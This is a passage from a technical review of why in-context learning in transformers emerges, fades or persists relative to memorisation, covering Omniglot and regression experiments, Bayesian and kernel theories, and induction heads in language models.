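The two thresholds explain much of the apparent conflict between theories. Nguyen and Reddy's theory compares how quickly the solutions are learned when capacity is ample, while Lu and colleagues' theory covers limited capacity and leaves out learning speed. In a transformer, learning speed can determine which solution appears first, and capacity can determine which one lasts.

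Cagnetta and Christensen's theory supports part of this account. In their task, a network with enough parameters, training and data should specialise however many topics there are. Permanent generalisation would then require a limit on the network or its training. That limit could be on training time rather than capacity, so their result doesn't show that capacity causes Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold.

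Lasting generalisation does not always require a limit on memorisation capacity. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, in-context learning persists even when the MLP can memorise every item, unless regularisation weakens the attention part. Copying from the context can bring the loss close to zero in this model, so memorising would reduce it very little. In the Markov-chain task, however, memorising gives a lower loss than generalising, so training continues to favour it.

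Raventós and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question either. Wider embeddings raised the threshold only in their small network. Longer training didn't change the threshold, but that could be due to either a capacity limit or very slow memorising.

A more direct test would be to enlarge only the second MLP in Gibson and colleagues' full transformer, train the network on several thousand chains, and check whether it memorises chains that the original network could not. The test would also need much longer runs with the original MLP, because a larger MLP may also learn faster.

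## Why in-context learning can fade with longer training

A network that generalises may start to memorise if training continues. Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks did this below the upper threshold, because memorising gave a lower training loss. The same shift can happen in item–label tasks, where it is more surprising because copying the matching label already gives the right answer.

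### A decline that the training loss hides

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated Chan and colleagues' Omniglot experiment with up to 50 million training steps, a hundred times as many as the original. Their standard network had 12 layers and an embedding dimension of D = 64. It learned K = 1,600 characters from training sequences that were all bursty.

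In-context accuracy rose to a peak and then slowly fell, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the absent-item probe rose slowly. Chan and colleagues had stopped training before the peak. They had seen in-context learning fade only when some sequences were non-bursty, which means copying cannot work in them.

The network must have stored something more general than whole sequences, such as the label of each character, because it saw at most 1.6 billion of about 10²⁷ possible sequences. Singh and colleagues describe the fading of in-context learning as the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

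The decline appears earlier on some probes than on others. In shorter runs with 12,800 classes, the score on the swapped-label probe rose above one half and then fell, while the usual new-label score had not yet declined. A network that has begun to prefer stored labels over conflicting labels in the context can still use the context for arbitrary labels.

### What speeds up or slows the decline

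Depth made no consistent difference. The 18-layer network had a lower peak than the 12-layer one, and the rate of decline was similar at all depths.

In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly in networks with wider embeddings. To test whether width simply makes in-context learning easier, Singh and colleagues also trained networks on data that could be solved only by in-context learning or only by in-weights learning. Width consistently helped only in-weights learning. They conclude that wide networks keep in-context learning for longer because the two strategies interfere less. Chen and colleagues also attribute the trade-off between the strategies to interference.

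More classes raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Increasing the drawings per class from 10 to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. When the total was fixed at 256,000 drawings, in-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160. A Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak, and an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning.

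Another experiment replaced the drawings with token embeddings from four LLaMA language models, using 3,200 classes of five similar tokens each. In-context learning never appeared with some starting weights, but whenever it did appear, it later faded, and sooner than it had with drawings.

The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the squared weights. With a suitable penalty, in-context accuracy no longer declined during the runs, though the network showed little or no in-weights learning. With coefficients above 0.0001, the penalty was too strong and the fading returned.

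Penalising only the attention weights did not stop in-context learning from fading, but penalising only the weights of the MLPs or the image encoder reduced the fading. Since other work had found that MLPs store learned associations, Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that in-weights learning displaces in-context learning.

### A penalty that shrinks the attention weight

Reddy did not see any fading in a two-layer network, and suggested that larger networks might slowly memorise their training data.

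Nguyen and Reddy found that a one-layer transformer could lose in-context learning too, provided they regularised its attention more heavily than its MLP. Their minimal model, in which a memory vote and an attention vote add up, explains why. As before, c is the weight given to labels from the context. Let R be the average odds that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. R is 1 while the MLP is guessing, and about 0.01 once it gives the right label a probability of 99 per cent. With a penalty of strength λ on c, the loss after in-context learning has formed is approximately

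loss = R·e^(−c) + λc²/2.

Raising c makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The two effects balance when c·eᶜ = R/λ, which gives

c = W(R/λ),

where W, the Lambert function, is the inverse of c·eᶜ. As the MLP memorises, R falls, so attention has less loss left to remove and the penalty pulls c down. With λ = 0.001, the balance shifts as follows:

| Odds R on the wrong label from the MLP alone | Attention weight c |
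|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

In-context accuracy can fall well before c reaches zero. Odds of 0.01 correspond to a memory vote of about 4.6. If the MLP's vote is about as strong on new items, where it is arbitrary, it will often outweigh a context vote of 1.75.

In-context learning fades slowly because attention multiplies the rate of memorising by e^(−c), which is about 1/190 at c = 5.25. Without a penalty, c would keep growing and in-context learning would last.

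The theory agrees with part of the Omniglot evidence. A penalty on attention alone should lead to fading, and a penalty on the MLP should discourage stored answers. But in-context learning also faded in the Omniglot networks trained without regularisation, which the theory does not predict. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty affects the different circuits of a larger model in ways that are hard to separate, but this cannot explain the fading in runs without a penalty.

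Singh and colleagues offer another possible reason. Attention always gives some weight to the wrong positions, so copying may never bring the loss quite as low as a stored answer can. Cross-entropy rewards even small gains in certainty, so over millions of steps it could favour memorising.

### The strategy that takes over

In *Strategy Coopetition*, Singh and colleagues looked for the cause of fading in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and no MLPs. In-context learning still faded, so fading requires neither a large network nor an MLP.

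The hybrid strategy described earlier, called "context-constrained in-weights learning" in the paper, replaced in-context learning. With this strategy, the network gives the stored label if that label is somewhere in the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both the pairs in the context and the stored pairs, but it relied increasingly on the stored ones. Even after Singh and colleagues trained the network 16 times as long, its accuracy reached only 0.08 per cent when the right label was absent from the context, compared with 0.008 per cent for guessing.

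The two strategies use almost the same circuit. Suppose the network learned during training to pair A with 7 and B with 3, and it now receives the swapped sequence "A 3, B 7, B ?".

- While in-context learning dominates, the circuit is an ordinary induction head. The first layer records B at the position of the 7, and the second layer copies the 7.
- Once the hybrid dominates, each label attends to itself in the first layer. The final B attends to the 3, because training tied them together, and the second layer copies the 3.

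In both cases the second layer attends to a label position that fits the query and copies the label from it, and only the information at that position changes. Singh and colleagues suspect that the first layer learns to turn each label into a typical vector for its character, which the second layer can match as it matched a drawing, but they could not verify this directly.

One test of this account combined weights from different moments of the same training run. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network made little difference, except at the very start of training. Combining the first layer from one moment with the second layer from later versions stopped the balance between the strategies from shifting. The change from copying by match to the hybrid therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

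### How the hybrid helps in-context learning form

It is not obvious why in-context learning appears at all if the hybrid eventually dominates. Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of network on sequences with reshuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve, and it made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of the ordinary run, by which point the hybrid was dominant. In-context learning therefore formed more easily when the data also allowed another strategy.

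Those borrowed weights came from a network that had once learned in context, so they might have kept something from that phase. For a stricter test, the researchers took weights from a network trained only on sequences that the hybrid could solve and matching could not. Weights taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still enabled in-context learning. Earlier and later weights did not, presumably because the second layer had not yet formed or had become too specialised.

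In-context learning does not help the hybrid in return. When the first layer was prevented from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid developed much as usual. A fully formed hybrid also blocks in-context learning. A network that had already learned the hybrid did not start to learn in context when it was switched to the ordinary data.

"Coopetition", a term from game theory, refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition. Singh and colleagues express it in a toy loss, which in simplified notation is

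loss = (E₁ + μ)·E₂ + α·|p|²·|q|².

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy. In-context learning has its own first-layer part, p, and the hybrid has q, but both errors also depend on the same second-layer parts. The last term penalises keeping p and q together.

In the simulations, q has more components than p and takes longer to learn, so in-context learning comes first and brings E₁ close to zero. If μ is positive, a loss of μ·E₂ remains, so training continues to improve the hybrid. As q grows, the last term drives p back to zero, and in-context learning fades. If μ is zero, fully learning either strategy removes the first term, so in-context learning stays because it is learned faster. The simulations also showed a brief setback in the hybrid just as in-context learning formed, and the researchers then found the same setback in the transformer's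 loss.

### Exact matches make in-context learning last

The toy loss suggests that in-context learning, already the faster strategy, would last if the data let it eventually do as well as the hybrid. The hybrid links a drawing to a fixed label, whereas in-context learning has to match it with another drawing of the same character, which may look quite different. Singh and colleagues therefore put an exact copy of the query drawing in the context. This did not make the character's label easier to store, because the character still had 20 drawings across the training data.

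With exact copies, in-context learning persisted, and accuracy on the swapped-label probe approached 100 per cent. A 12-layer network also showed no sign of decline, but that result is less conclusive because in-context learning had not completely faded in the ordinary 12-layer network by the end of training.

This explanation helps to reconcile the earlier results. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context contains an exact match for the query, and in Reddy's task it contains a nearly exact one. Imperfect matches therefore do little or no harm to copying in either task, so copying should last unless a penalty on attention puts it at a disadvantage. In the Omniglot experiments, the matching drawings differ, which gives memorising an advantage even without a penalty. The explanation also fits the steeper decline with more drawings per class. Nobody has tested it by varying the similarity of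 the matches in small steps.

### Whether memorising replaces copying

In *Strategy Coopetition*, the network with longer training stops using the pairings of items and labels in the context and chooses labels from stored associations instead. It still copies the chosen label from the context and can hardly produce it otherwise.

Other networks may come closer to pure recall. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs and used fewer classes and drawings, accuracy rose significantly on tests without the label in the context. Nguyen and Reddy's network has an MLP that can store labels, but their absent-item probe cannot rule out a hybrid because the context almost always contains both labels.

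In a third kind of task, stored knowledge is useful only in combination with the context. *Softmax ≥ Linear* uses points on a sphere, each labelled by the nearest of five hidden class vectors. The network is given 30 labelled points and must label another. To make memorising possible, the paper uses only K sets of class vectors in training and adds an MLP to a single attention layer. The same point can have different labels under different sets, so a network that has stored the sets still needs the context to identify which one applies.

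In-context learning appeared and then faded with 4, 8 or 16 sets, whereas models memorised immediately at K = 2 and relied on the context for longer at K = 512 and 2,048. At K = 16, accuracy on new sets fell after its peak while accuracy on the training sets continued to improve. The attention weights at the peak resembled those of a simple voting rule, in which each labelled point votes for its own label and nearby points count for more, but by the end of training they no longer did. Recognition has the advantage here because the stored vectors determine the boundaries between classes exactly, while a vote among 30 points can only approximate them.

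### Resetting the embeddings

In-context learning can also fail on new tokens while still working on familiar ones. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes structural in-context learning, which works even on tokens with random, untrained embeddings, from conditional in-context learning, which may work only on tokens the network was trained on.

In the main task, a small transformer receives a phrase such as "dog is happy" and a query such as "dog", and has to produce "happy dog dog". If the query is "happy", the answer follows a different pattern, so the network must determine whether the query is a noun or an adjective. It can infer this from whether the word comes before or after "is", or store it in the word's embedding. Ten per cent of the 10,000 words can be either a noun or an adjective, and for these only the context helps.

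Accuracy on new tokens with random embeddings peaked early and then fell to zero, although with most word distributions the network still used the context for at least some familiar words. The embeddings of nouns and adjectives had formed separate clusters, far from the random vectors the network started with. New tokens therefore didn't resemble the embeddings that the later layers usually received. In-context learning on new tokens disappeared at about the time a simple classifier could first identify a word's part of speech from its embedding.

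Anand and colleagues prevented this by replacing all the embeddings with new random ones every 1,000 steps, a method called active forgetting. No embedding then lasts long enough to store much about its word, and the rest of the network keeps training on random vectors. Accuracy on new tokens became nearly perfect for every word distribution they tried, but the network could no longer memorise common words. When they stopped the resets partway through training, the network learned common words in its weights and still used the context for rare and new ones. Increasing weight decay tenfold had little or no effect on the failure with rare tokens.

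They found the same pattern in a version of Chan and colleagues' item–label task with learned token embeddings. In-context learning disappeared abruptly on new tokens but lasted on familiar tokens with new labels. This fits the exact-match explanation, since a token's embedding is identical each time it appears in a sequence. However, they also gave tokens random labels in some training sequences, which makes stored labels less reliable. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of exact matches.

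Larger models had a similar weakness. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters at first learned to complete simple syllogisms containing an untrained token, but its accuracy on them then fell below chance, while its accuracy with ordinary letters became nearly perfect. Anand and colleagues used a gentler form of forgetting on GPT-2 large. They fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps, replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random embeddings and restoring the original embeddings after each step. Accuracy with untrained tokens rose from 2 to 92.7 per cent, while accuracy with ordinary ones fell by only one percentage point.

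### When fading has and has not appeared

The number of training tasks, K, has a similar effect in several kinds of task. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their transformers memorised immediately when K was low, generalised and then memorised when it was moderate, and often kept generalising to the end of training when it was high. Turnbull and Simon attribute the result at moderate K to underfitting, because in their theory generalising is an early stage of memorising. In item–label tasks, the quality of the match and the regularisation also matter.

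| Conditions | Course of in-context learning | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very few tasks or classes | Hardly appears | Memorising is faster |
| A moderate number of tasks, with stored tasks predicting better than the context alone | Appears, then fades | Memorising is slower but gives a lower loss |
| Very many tasks | Often lasts for the whole run | Memorising is very slow or incomplete |
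| Item–label task with different drawings of the same character | Appears, then fades | Matches are imperfect |
| Item–label task with exact or nearly exact matches | Lasts | Stored labels offer little or no further gain |
| Exact matches, with a heavier penalty on attention than on the MLP | Appears, then fades | The attention weight costs more than it saves |
| Different drawings, with a moderate penalty on all weights | Lasts in the runs tested | Storing labels seems to need larger weights |

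Whether in-context learning appears to last depends on how long the researchers trained the network. Training for 50 million steps revealed a decline that was not visible after 500,000, and with 12,800 classes the decline takes even longer. It may also be temporary. In one of Singh and colleagues' two-layer networks with MLPs, trained on 12,800 classes with five drawings each, in-context learning faded and later came back.

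## Theory: generalising as a simpler or unfinished form of memorising

Theories of competing circuits explain which of two mechanisms forms first and which one lasts, but they explain less about why training produces ridge regression at all when the memorising predictor has a lower training loss. One answer is that generalising is the simpler solution, so training favours it until the evidence for memorising builds up. Another is that a network that generalises is partway through learning to memorise.

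### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues describe a transformer's output as a weighted average,

prediction = p·M + (1 − p)·G,

where M is the output of the memorising predictor and G that of the generalising predictor. They treat training as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use, so p is the probability of the memorising predictor given the training data so far. After t training steps,

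p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η = γ·t^(1−α)·A − (c_M^β − c_G^β)·log 2.

A is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. The complexities c_M and c_G are measured in bits and are, in theory, the length of the shortest program that computes each predictor, which nobody can calculate in general. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by writing each predictor in Python, compressing the code and its data with four compression tools, and taking the size of the smallest file. The memorising predictor's file contains all K tasks, so it grows with K, while the generalising predictor's file stays the same size.

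At the start of training t is small, so the complexity term dominates and p is close to 0. The other term grows with t until it exceeds the complexity term and memorising takes over. With α at 0.5, γ·A at 0.1 and the complexity term at 10, p is 0.7 per cent at step 2,500, 50 per cent at step 10,000 and 99.3 per cent at step 22,500. If more tasks doubled the complexity term and halved the advantage, p would not reach 50 per cent until step 160,000. This delay is the model's explanation for why generalising fades at moderate K and seems permanent at high K.

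Wurgaft and colleagues tested the equation on their three tasks: predicting draws from urns, regression, and item–label classification with noisy items and two labels. For each combination of context length, dimension and MLP width, they trained 11 networks with different values of K and recorded their outputs throughout training, which gave 72 sets of results. They fitted only α, β and γ, using 80 per cent of the combinations of K and training time, and kept the rest for testing. On average, the equation explained 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' outputs in regression and agreed with 92 per cent of their answers in classification. In the urn task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.97.

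The three parameters take new values in each of the 72 sets, but fitting a separate weight at every point, as Park and colleagues did for Markov chains, would require more than 900 parameters for many of the sets. All three of the model's parameters proved necessary. Without β the model penalised complexity too heavily, and without α it predicted memorising far too early.

A harder test is predicting when generalising gives way to memorising. With η set to zero, the predicted time grows faster than linearly with K. Wurgaft and colleagues found this growth in the urn task when they trained networks for up to 10 million steps, although the last two networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted. These runs used a gradually decreasing learning rate. With a constant rate, some networks levelled off before they had fully memorised, which contradicts the equation.

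The equation also implies that an untrained network generalises perfectly, so Wurgaft and colleagues left out the part of training before some mixture of the two predictors came close to the network's outputs. In three classification settings, the networks memorised small sets of items more readily than the file sizes suggested, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. Wider MLPs also memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased. The model can describe this effect, but it did not predict it.

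### The same trade-off inside the network

A Python file may be a poor guide to what is simple for a transformer. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead measured complexity in the trained networks, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They used two-layer transformers, eight-dimensional regression tasks and contexts of 16 examples, with K ranging from 1 to 32,768.

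Each larger set of tasks contained all the smaller ones, so every network had trained on one shared task. The researchers gave all the networks the same 512 sequences from that task and treated each network's 8,192 predictions as a single point in a space with one dimension per prediction. They then looked for the directions in which these points varied most, without using either predictor. The second direction roughly matched the difference between memorising and ridge regression. With intermediate K, a network's path bent towards ridge regression before turning to the memorising predictor. The first two directions captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation, so they miss much of how the networks developed.

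To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues use a result from Bayesian statistics. After n training samples, the cost of a solution is roughly

n·(average loss) + λ·log n.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. A solution that still works after many small changes to the weights has a low λ. Suppose memorising lowers the average loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 20. With 1,000 samples, memorising reduces the total loss by 10 but adds a complexity penalty of 138 (20 × ln 1,000), so generalising is better. Memorising becomes better above about 20,000 samples.

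Carroll and colleagues estimated λ in their transformers and report that the results support this explanation. However, the formula strictly describes a Bayesian learner, which gradient descent only resembles. Wurgaft and colleagues add that λ depends on the network's design, so it cannot be calculated for the ideal predictors, and the account remains qualitative.

Both accounts assume that training prefers simple solutions. Cagnetta and Christensen call the Bayesian mixture "phenomenological" for this reason. In their own theory of the urn task, the preference comes from the form of the predictors. The generalising predictor is almost a linear function of the ball counts, while the memorising predictor is exponential in them because it multiplies together one probability for every ball drawn. Turnbull and Simon find a similar relation in regression, which lets them describe what an unfinished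 memoriser would compute.

### Learning without new features

Turnbull and Simon replace the transformer with kernel regression. This method predicts the answer for a new context from its similarity to the training contexts, using a fixed similarity function. It can only change how much weight it gives to features it already has, whereas a transformer can learn new features, for example by developing a head that attends to matching tokens.

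The whole context, x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N, x_query, forms one long vector z. The researchers consider similarity functions that depend only on the lengths of two such vectors and their dot product, which they approximate by a series:

similarity(z, z′) ≈ c₀ + c₁(z·z′) + (c₂/2)(z·z′)² + (c₃/6)(z·z′)³ + …

The term with power 3 lets the method fit polynomials of degree 3, which are sums of products of three numbers from the context. The coefficients shrink quickly as the power increases, so the method needs much more data to learn the high-degree parts of its target than the low-degree parts.

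### Why the degree-3 part generalises

The target of kernel regression is the memorising predictor, because that has the lowest expected loss on the K training tasks. Turnbull and Simon split this target by degree:

1. Reversing the sign of every x and y in the context reverses the right answer. Only odd degrees can therefore appear.
2. The degree-1 part is w̄·x_query, where w̄ is the average of the training weight vectors. It makes no use of the examples.
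3. The main degree-3 term is proportional to (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·x_query. The sum tends to point in the direction of the true weight vector w, whether or not w was in training. How far the predictor relies on it depends mainly on the mean and covariance of the training tasks.
4. Terms of degree 5 and 7 can contain two or three copies of that sum multiplied together. They pull the estimate towards particular training tasks. Their size depends on higher-order statistics, such as how lopsided the set of tasks is (third order) and how common extreme values are (fourth order).
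5. A normal distribution is completely described by its mean and covariance. Its cumulants, which measure what each higher order adds to the lower ones, are all zero from the third order on. Ridge regression is the best predictor for normally distributed tasks, so it lacks the terms that pull towards particular tasks, and its main part is the degree-3 term.

In the earlier example, with training slopes of −1 and +1 and noise variance 0.25, the memorising predictor's estimate of the slope is exactly tanh(4S), where S is the sum of xᵢyᵢ. This is close to −1 or +1 unless S is near zero. If the inputs have variance 1, the best degree-3 approximation corresponds to a slope of S/(N + 2.25). For 16 examples with a true slope of 0.4, S is about 6.4, so the memorising predictor gives 1.00, the degree-3 approximation gives 0.35, and ridge regression gives about 0.39. Any other symmetric set of slopes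 with a mean square of 1 would give the same degree-3 formula but a different memorising predictor.

The match with ridge regression is only approximate. When noise is low, the degree-3 part recovers a fraction N/(N + D + 1) of the true weights, where D is the number of dimensions. This is 64 per cent for D = 8 and N = 16. Ridge regression also contains a degree-5 term, which adds another 21 percentage points. A network that stopped at degree 3 would therefore generalise noticeably worse than ridge regression unless the context was much longer than D.

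On this theory, learning the degree-3 part takes about N²D²/2 training sequences, whatever the number of tasks, K. K still matters because a random set of K tasks never exactly matches the statistics of a normal distribution. Its accidental higher-order cumulants shrink roughly as 1/√K, so quadrupling K halves them and leaves less to learn in the later terms.

### Four tasks and a billion sequences

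If the statistics matter more than the number of tasks, a few well-chosen tasks should be enough. Turnbull and Simon tested this with K = 4 tasks in D = 3 dimensions and contexts of N = 96 examples. They gave the tasks a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction, which puts the four weight vectors at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

The learner was a random-feature network, a two-layer network whose first layer is fixed at random values. It behaves much like kernel regression but can handle far more data. Its error on new tasks began to fall after about a million sequences and became very low. It still showed no sign of memorising the four tasks when training ended after nearly a billion sequences.

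This shows that a network can generalise without thousands of tasks or learned features, but it was a single run in a favourable setting. With 96 examples in three dimensions, the degree-3 part recovers 96 per cent of the weights, and the long context also makes the memorising terms small. The theory predicts that even this network would memorise given unlimited data. A similar network with eight tasks, four dimensions and five examples per context did memorise during its run, and its error on new tasks began rising again after about 10 million sequences.

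Turnbull and Simon also reproduced the effect of task diversity in random-feature networks. With eight dimensions, error on new tasks stayed close to the memorising predictor's up to K = 4, then moved towards ridge regression's until about K = 64. They stopped each run near the expected degree-3 optimum, so this experiment measures how good the early solution is but not how long it lasts.

### Removing fourth-order statistics from 256 tasks

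The comparison between transformers trained on different sets of 256 tasks matters more, because transformers do learn features. Turnbull and Simon used 12-layer networks, with D = 8 and N = 16. One task set was an ordinary random set. For the others, they combined 128 vectors with their negatives, which removes all odd-order cumulants, and then adjusted the vectors to reduce the fourth-order cumulants to 30 per cent of their original size or to almost zero.

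Networks trained on the ordinary set eventually memorised. Those trained on data with reduced fourth-order statistics also memorised, but later, and those trained on data with almost no fourth-order statistics kept generalising.

The ordinary and adjusted sets also differ in their odd-order statistics, so the cleanest comparison is between the two adjusted sets, and it supports the theory. An adjusted set might also have given memorising less of an advantage, but the memorising predictors for the different sets differed only slightly in their error on new tasks. The short training is a more serious limitation. The runs used about 19 million sequences, compared with 128 million in the main experiment of Raventós and colleagues, so the models that kept generalising may just not have trained long enough to memorise.

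### Where the theories disagree

The Bayesian mixture describes a network's outputs and could be true of many kinds of circuit. The kernel account makes a stronger claim, that fading needs no competing circuits at all. Taken literally, the theories lead to different expectations:

| | Fit against complexity | Unfinished memorising | Competing circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of generalising | No prediction, since early training is left out | Gradual from the beginning | Sudden, after a plateau |
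| Runs that differ only in their random seed, near a boundary | Similar mixtures of both predictors | Similar to each other | Some generalise and others memorise |
| What delays memorising | Tasks that take longer to describe, or a smaller gain in loss | Weaker higher-order statistics | Slow storage or limited capacity |
| Does generalising last? | Only if memorising has no advantage in loss | Not with unlimited data | It can, above a finite K |

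Abrupt onset is the best evidence for circuits. With fixed features, gradient descent reduces the error in each component at a constant relative rate. A component therefore takes about 22 times as long to become 90 per cent learned as to become 10 per cent learned, so its learning curve cannot stay flat for most of a run and then rise suddenly. Induction heads appear suddenly, and the clamping experiments traced this to parts that have to develop together. However, that evidence comes from copying tasks, for which the kernel theory has not been worked out.

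Nguyen and Reddy found a split between seeds near their threshold, which also favours the circuits theory. The average of those runs could look just like a smooth Bayesian mixture, so researchers need to plot individual runs to distinguish the theories.

The experiment with 256 tasks counts against a theory based only on the number of tasks, which gives no reason for fading to depend on the tasks' fourth-order statistics. The result is also hard to explain with the complexity account. A set made of 128 vectors and their negatives takes about half as many numbers to describe as 256 unrelated vectors, so it should be easier to memorise, yet the networks memorised it later. The complexity account could still be right if memorising had a sufficiently smaller advantage in training loss on the adjusted sets.

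If generalising were always a stage on the way to memorising, slowing it should also slow memorising. Gibson and colleagues found that slowing the induction head did not delay memorising in networks trained on few Markov chains. However, the memorising circuit in that test used unigram statistics, while the induction head uses bigrams, so the circuit was not a finished form of the induction head's solution. Singh and colleagues found a partial overlap in the item–label task, where the hybrid strategy that replaced in-context learning used the same second layer but had its own first-layer mechanism.

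The hybrid also shows a weakness in fitting outputs alone. On ordinary training sequences, it gives the same answer as the memorising predictor, even though it needs the label to be in the context. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their equation only to sequences from the training tasks, where the hybrid and the memorising predictor would be hard to tell apart.

The theories' predictions differ most for very long training. Gibson and colleagues expect that networks never memorise above their upper threshold, whereas the Bayesian equation gives a finite wait for every K at which memorising has some advantage. Wurgaft and colleagues use this to dispute the claim of Raventós and colleagues that, with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their own regression networks with 256 or 512 tasks, the outputs moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorising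 predictor during training, but faster towards the latter. Both observations can be true, since the first concerns the distance from ridge regression and the second the relative distance from the two predictors. Nobody has followed this trend to its end, so it is unknown whether such networks would eventually memorise. The networks that levelled off early are a reason not to extrapolate too confidently.

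### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could use the regression task to directly compare the effects of the number of tasks and their statistics. They could build sets of 1,024 tasks with the same mean, covariance, and third- and fourth-order statistics as an ordinary set of 256, then train many networks on each. If higher-order statistics control memorising, the two groups of networks should begin to memorise at about the same time. If storage time, capacity or description length controls it, the networks with 1,024 tasks should memorise later. The researchers would also have to adjust the sets so that memorising lowered training loss by the same amount in each, because the Bayesian equation depends on that reduction.

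Training with many seeds would provide a second test. If the networks all shifted gradually from one predictor to the other as K changed, that would favour a mixture or an unfinished memoriser. If they split into two groups at the same value of K, that would favour competing circuits. Looking for shared parts inside the networks would be less decisive. Besides the query, both predictors use only Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and a similar sum over the inputs, so even two separate circuits might share the parts that compute these sums.

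### Beyond linear regression

Turnbull and Simon derive their result only for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. They have not proved that their method for splitting the target by degree works in general, although it closely matched numerical calculations for several similarity functions. They believe generalising is contained in the low-degree part of memorising in other tasks too, but leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to future work.

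The idea does not directly apply to item–label tasks. The memorising predictor in these tasks ignores the context and returns the stored label, so no part of it, of any degree, copies a label from an example.

Learned features may also change how a network responds to more training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner with one that learns features, on functions that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs. With the total number of training sequences fixed at 1.2 million, increasing the number of training tasks, K, from 24 to 192 narrowed the gap between performance on new and training tasks for both learners. The kernel learner improved on new tasks but became less accurate on the training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on new tasks.

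## Evidence from language models

Theories that depend on the number of training tasks are hard to test on language models, because nobody can count the tasks in a large body of text or list the answers a model has stored. Researchers can still look for the circuits found in toy models, remove them, or change the training text and record the effect on the circuits. Most of this work concerns induction heads.

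### The early jump in in-context learning

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This difference was below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there, whatever the size of the model. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

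Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the change was large enough to cause a bump in the training loss. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither change. The new ability also caused new mistakes. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at completing the repeated phrase "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

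The two changes could have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key just before it:

blended key at position j = σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁,

where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. A head can then find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and deeper models did so sooner than before. Ablations gave more direct evidence. In small attention-only models, they traced almost all of the in-context learning to induction heads.

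*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson and colleagues, rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium but correlational for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models. Even in smaller models, MLPs make ablations harder to interpret because, as they note, an MLP might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with one.

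In a 40-layer model, the researchers found a few heads that copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One matched words across English, French and German, and another matched lines of text built on the same template. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

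### Induction heads and task-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues' measure uses the loss late in a text, which falls whenever the model learns to repeat a name. The measure can therefore improve without any gain in few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tracked both the loss measure and few-shot accuracy in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

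They compared induction heads with heads that carry a task vector, which they call a function vector. To find the second kind, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, then inserted this average into prompts for the same task with shuffled example labels. If the correct answer became more likely, the head carried information about the task.

The top 2 per cent of heads on each measure hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models did not overlap at all. However, heads that scored highly on one measure usually scored fairly highly on the other, so removing induction heads tends to remove some task-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest task-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. When they kept the strongest induction heads, removing task-vector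 heads still seriously reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Olsson and colleagues' loss measure gave the opposite result for models with more than 345 million parameters. Induction heads mattered more in these models, although less clearly as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. To name a country's capital after a few examples, a model needs to recognise the task and recall the answer. The closest counterpart in toy models is Gibson and colleagues' task recognition head, not the induction head.

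In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and task-vector heads around step 16,000. Many task-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help task-vector heads to develop, though they concede that some task-vector heads never behaved like induction heads.

### Training with less copying, or more

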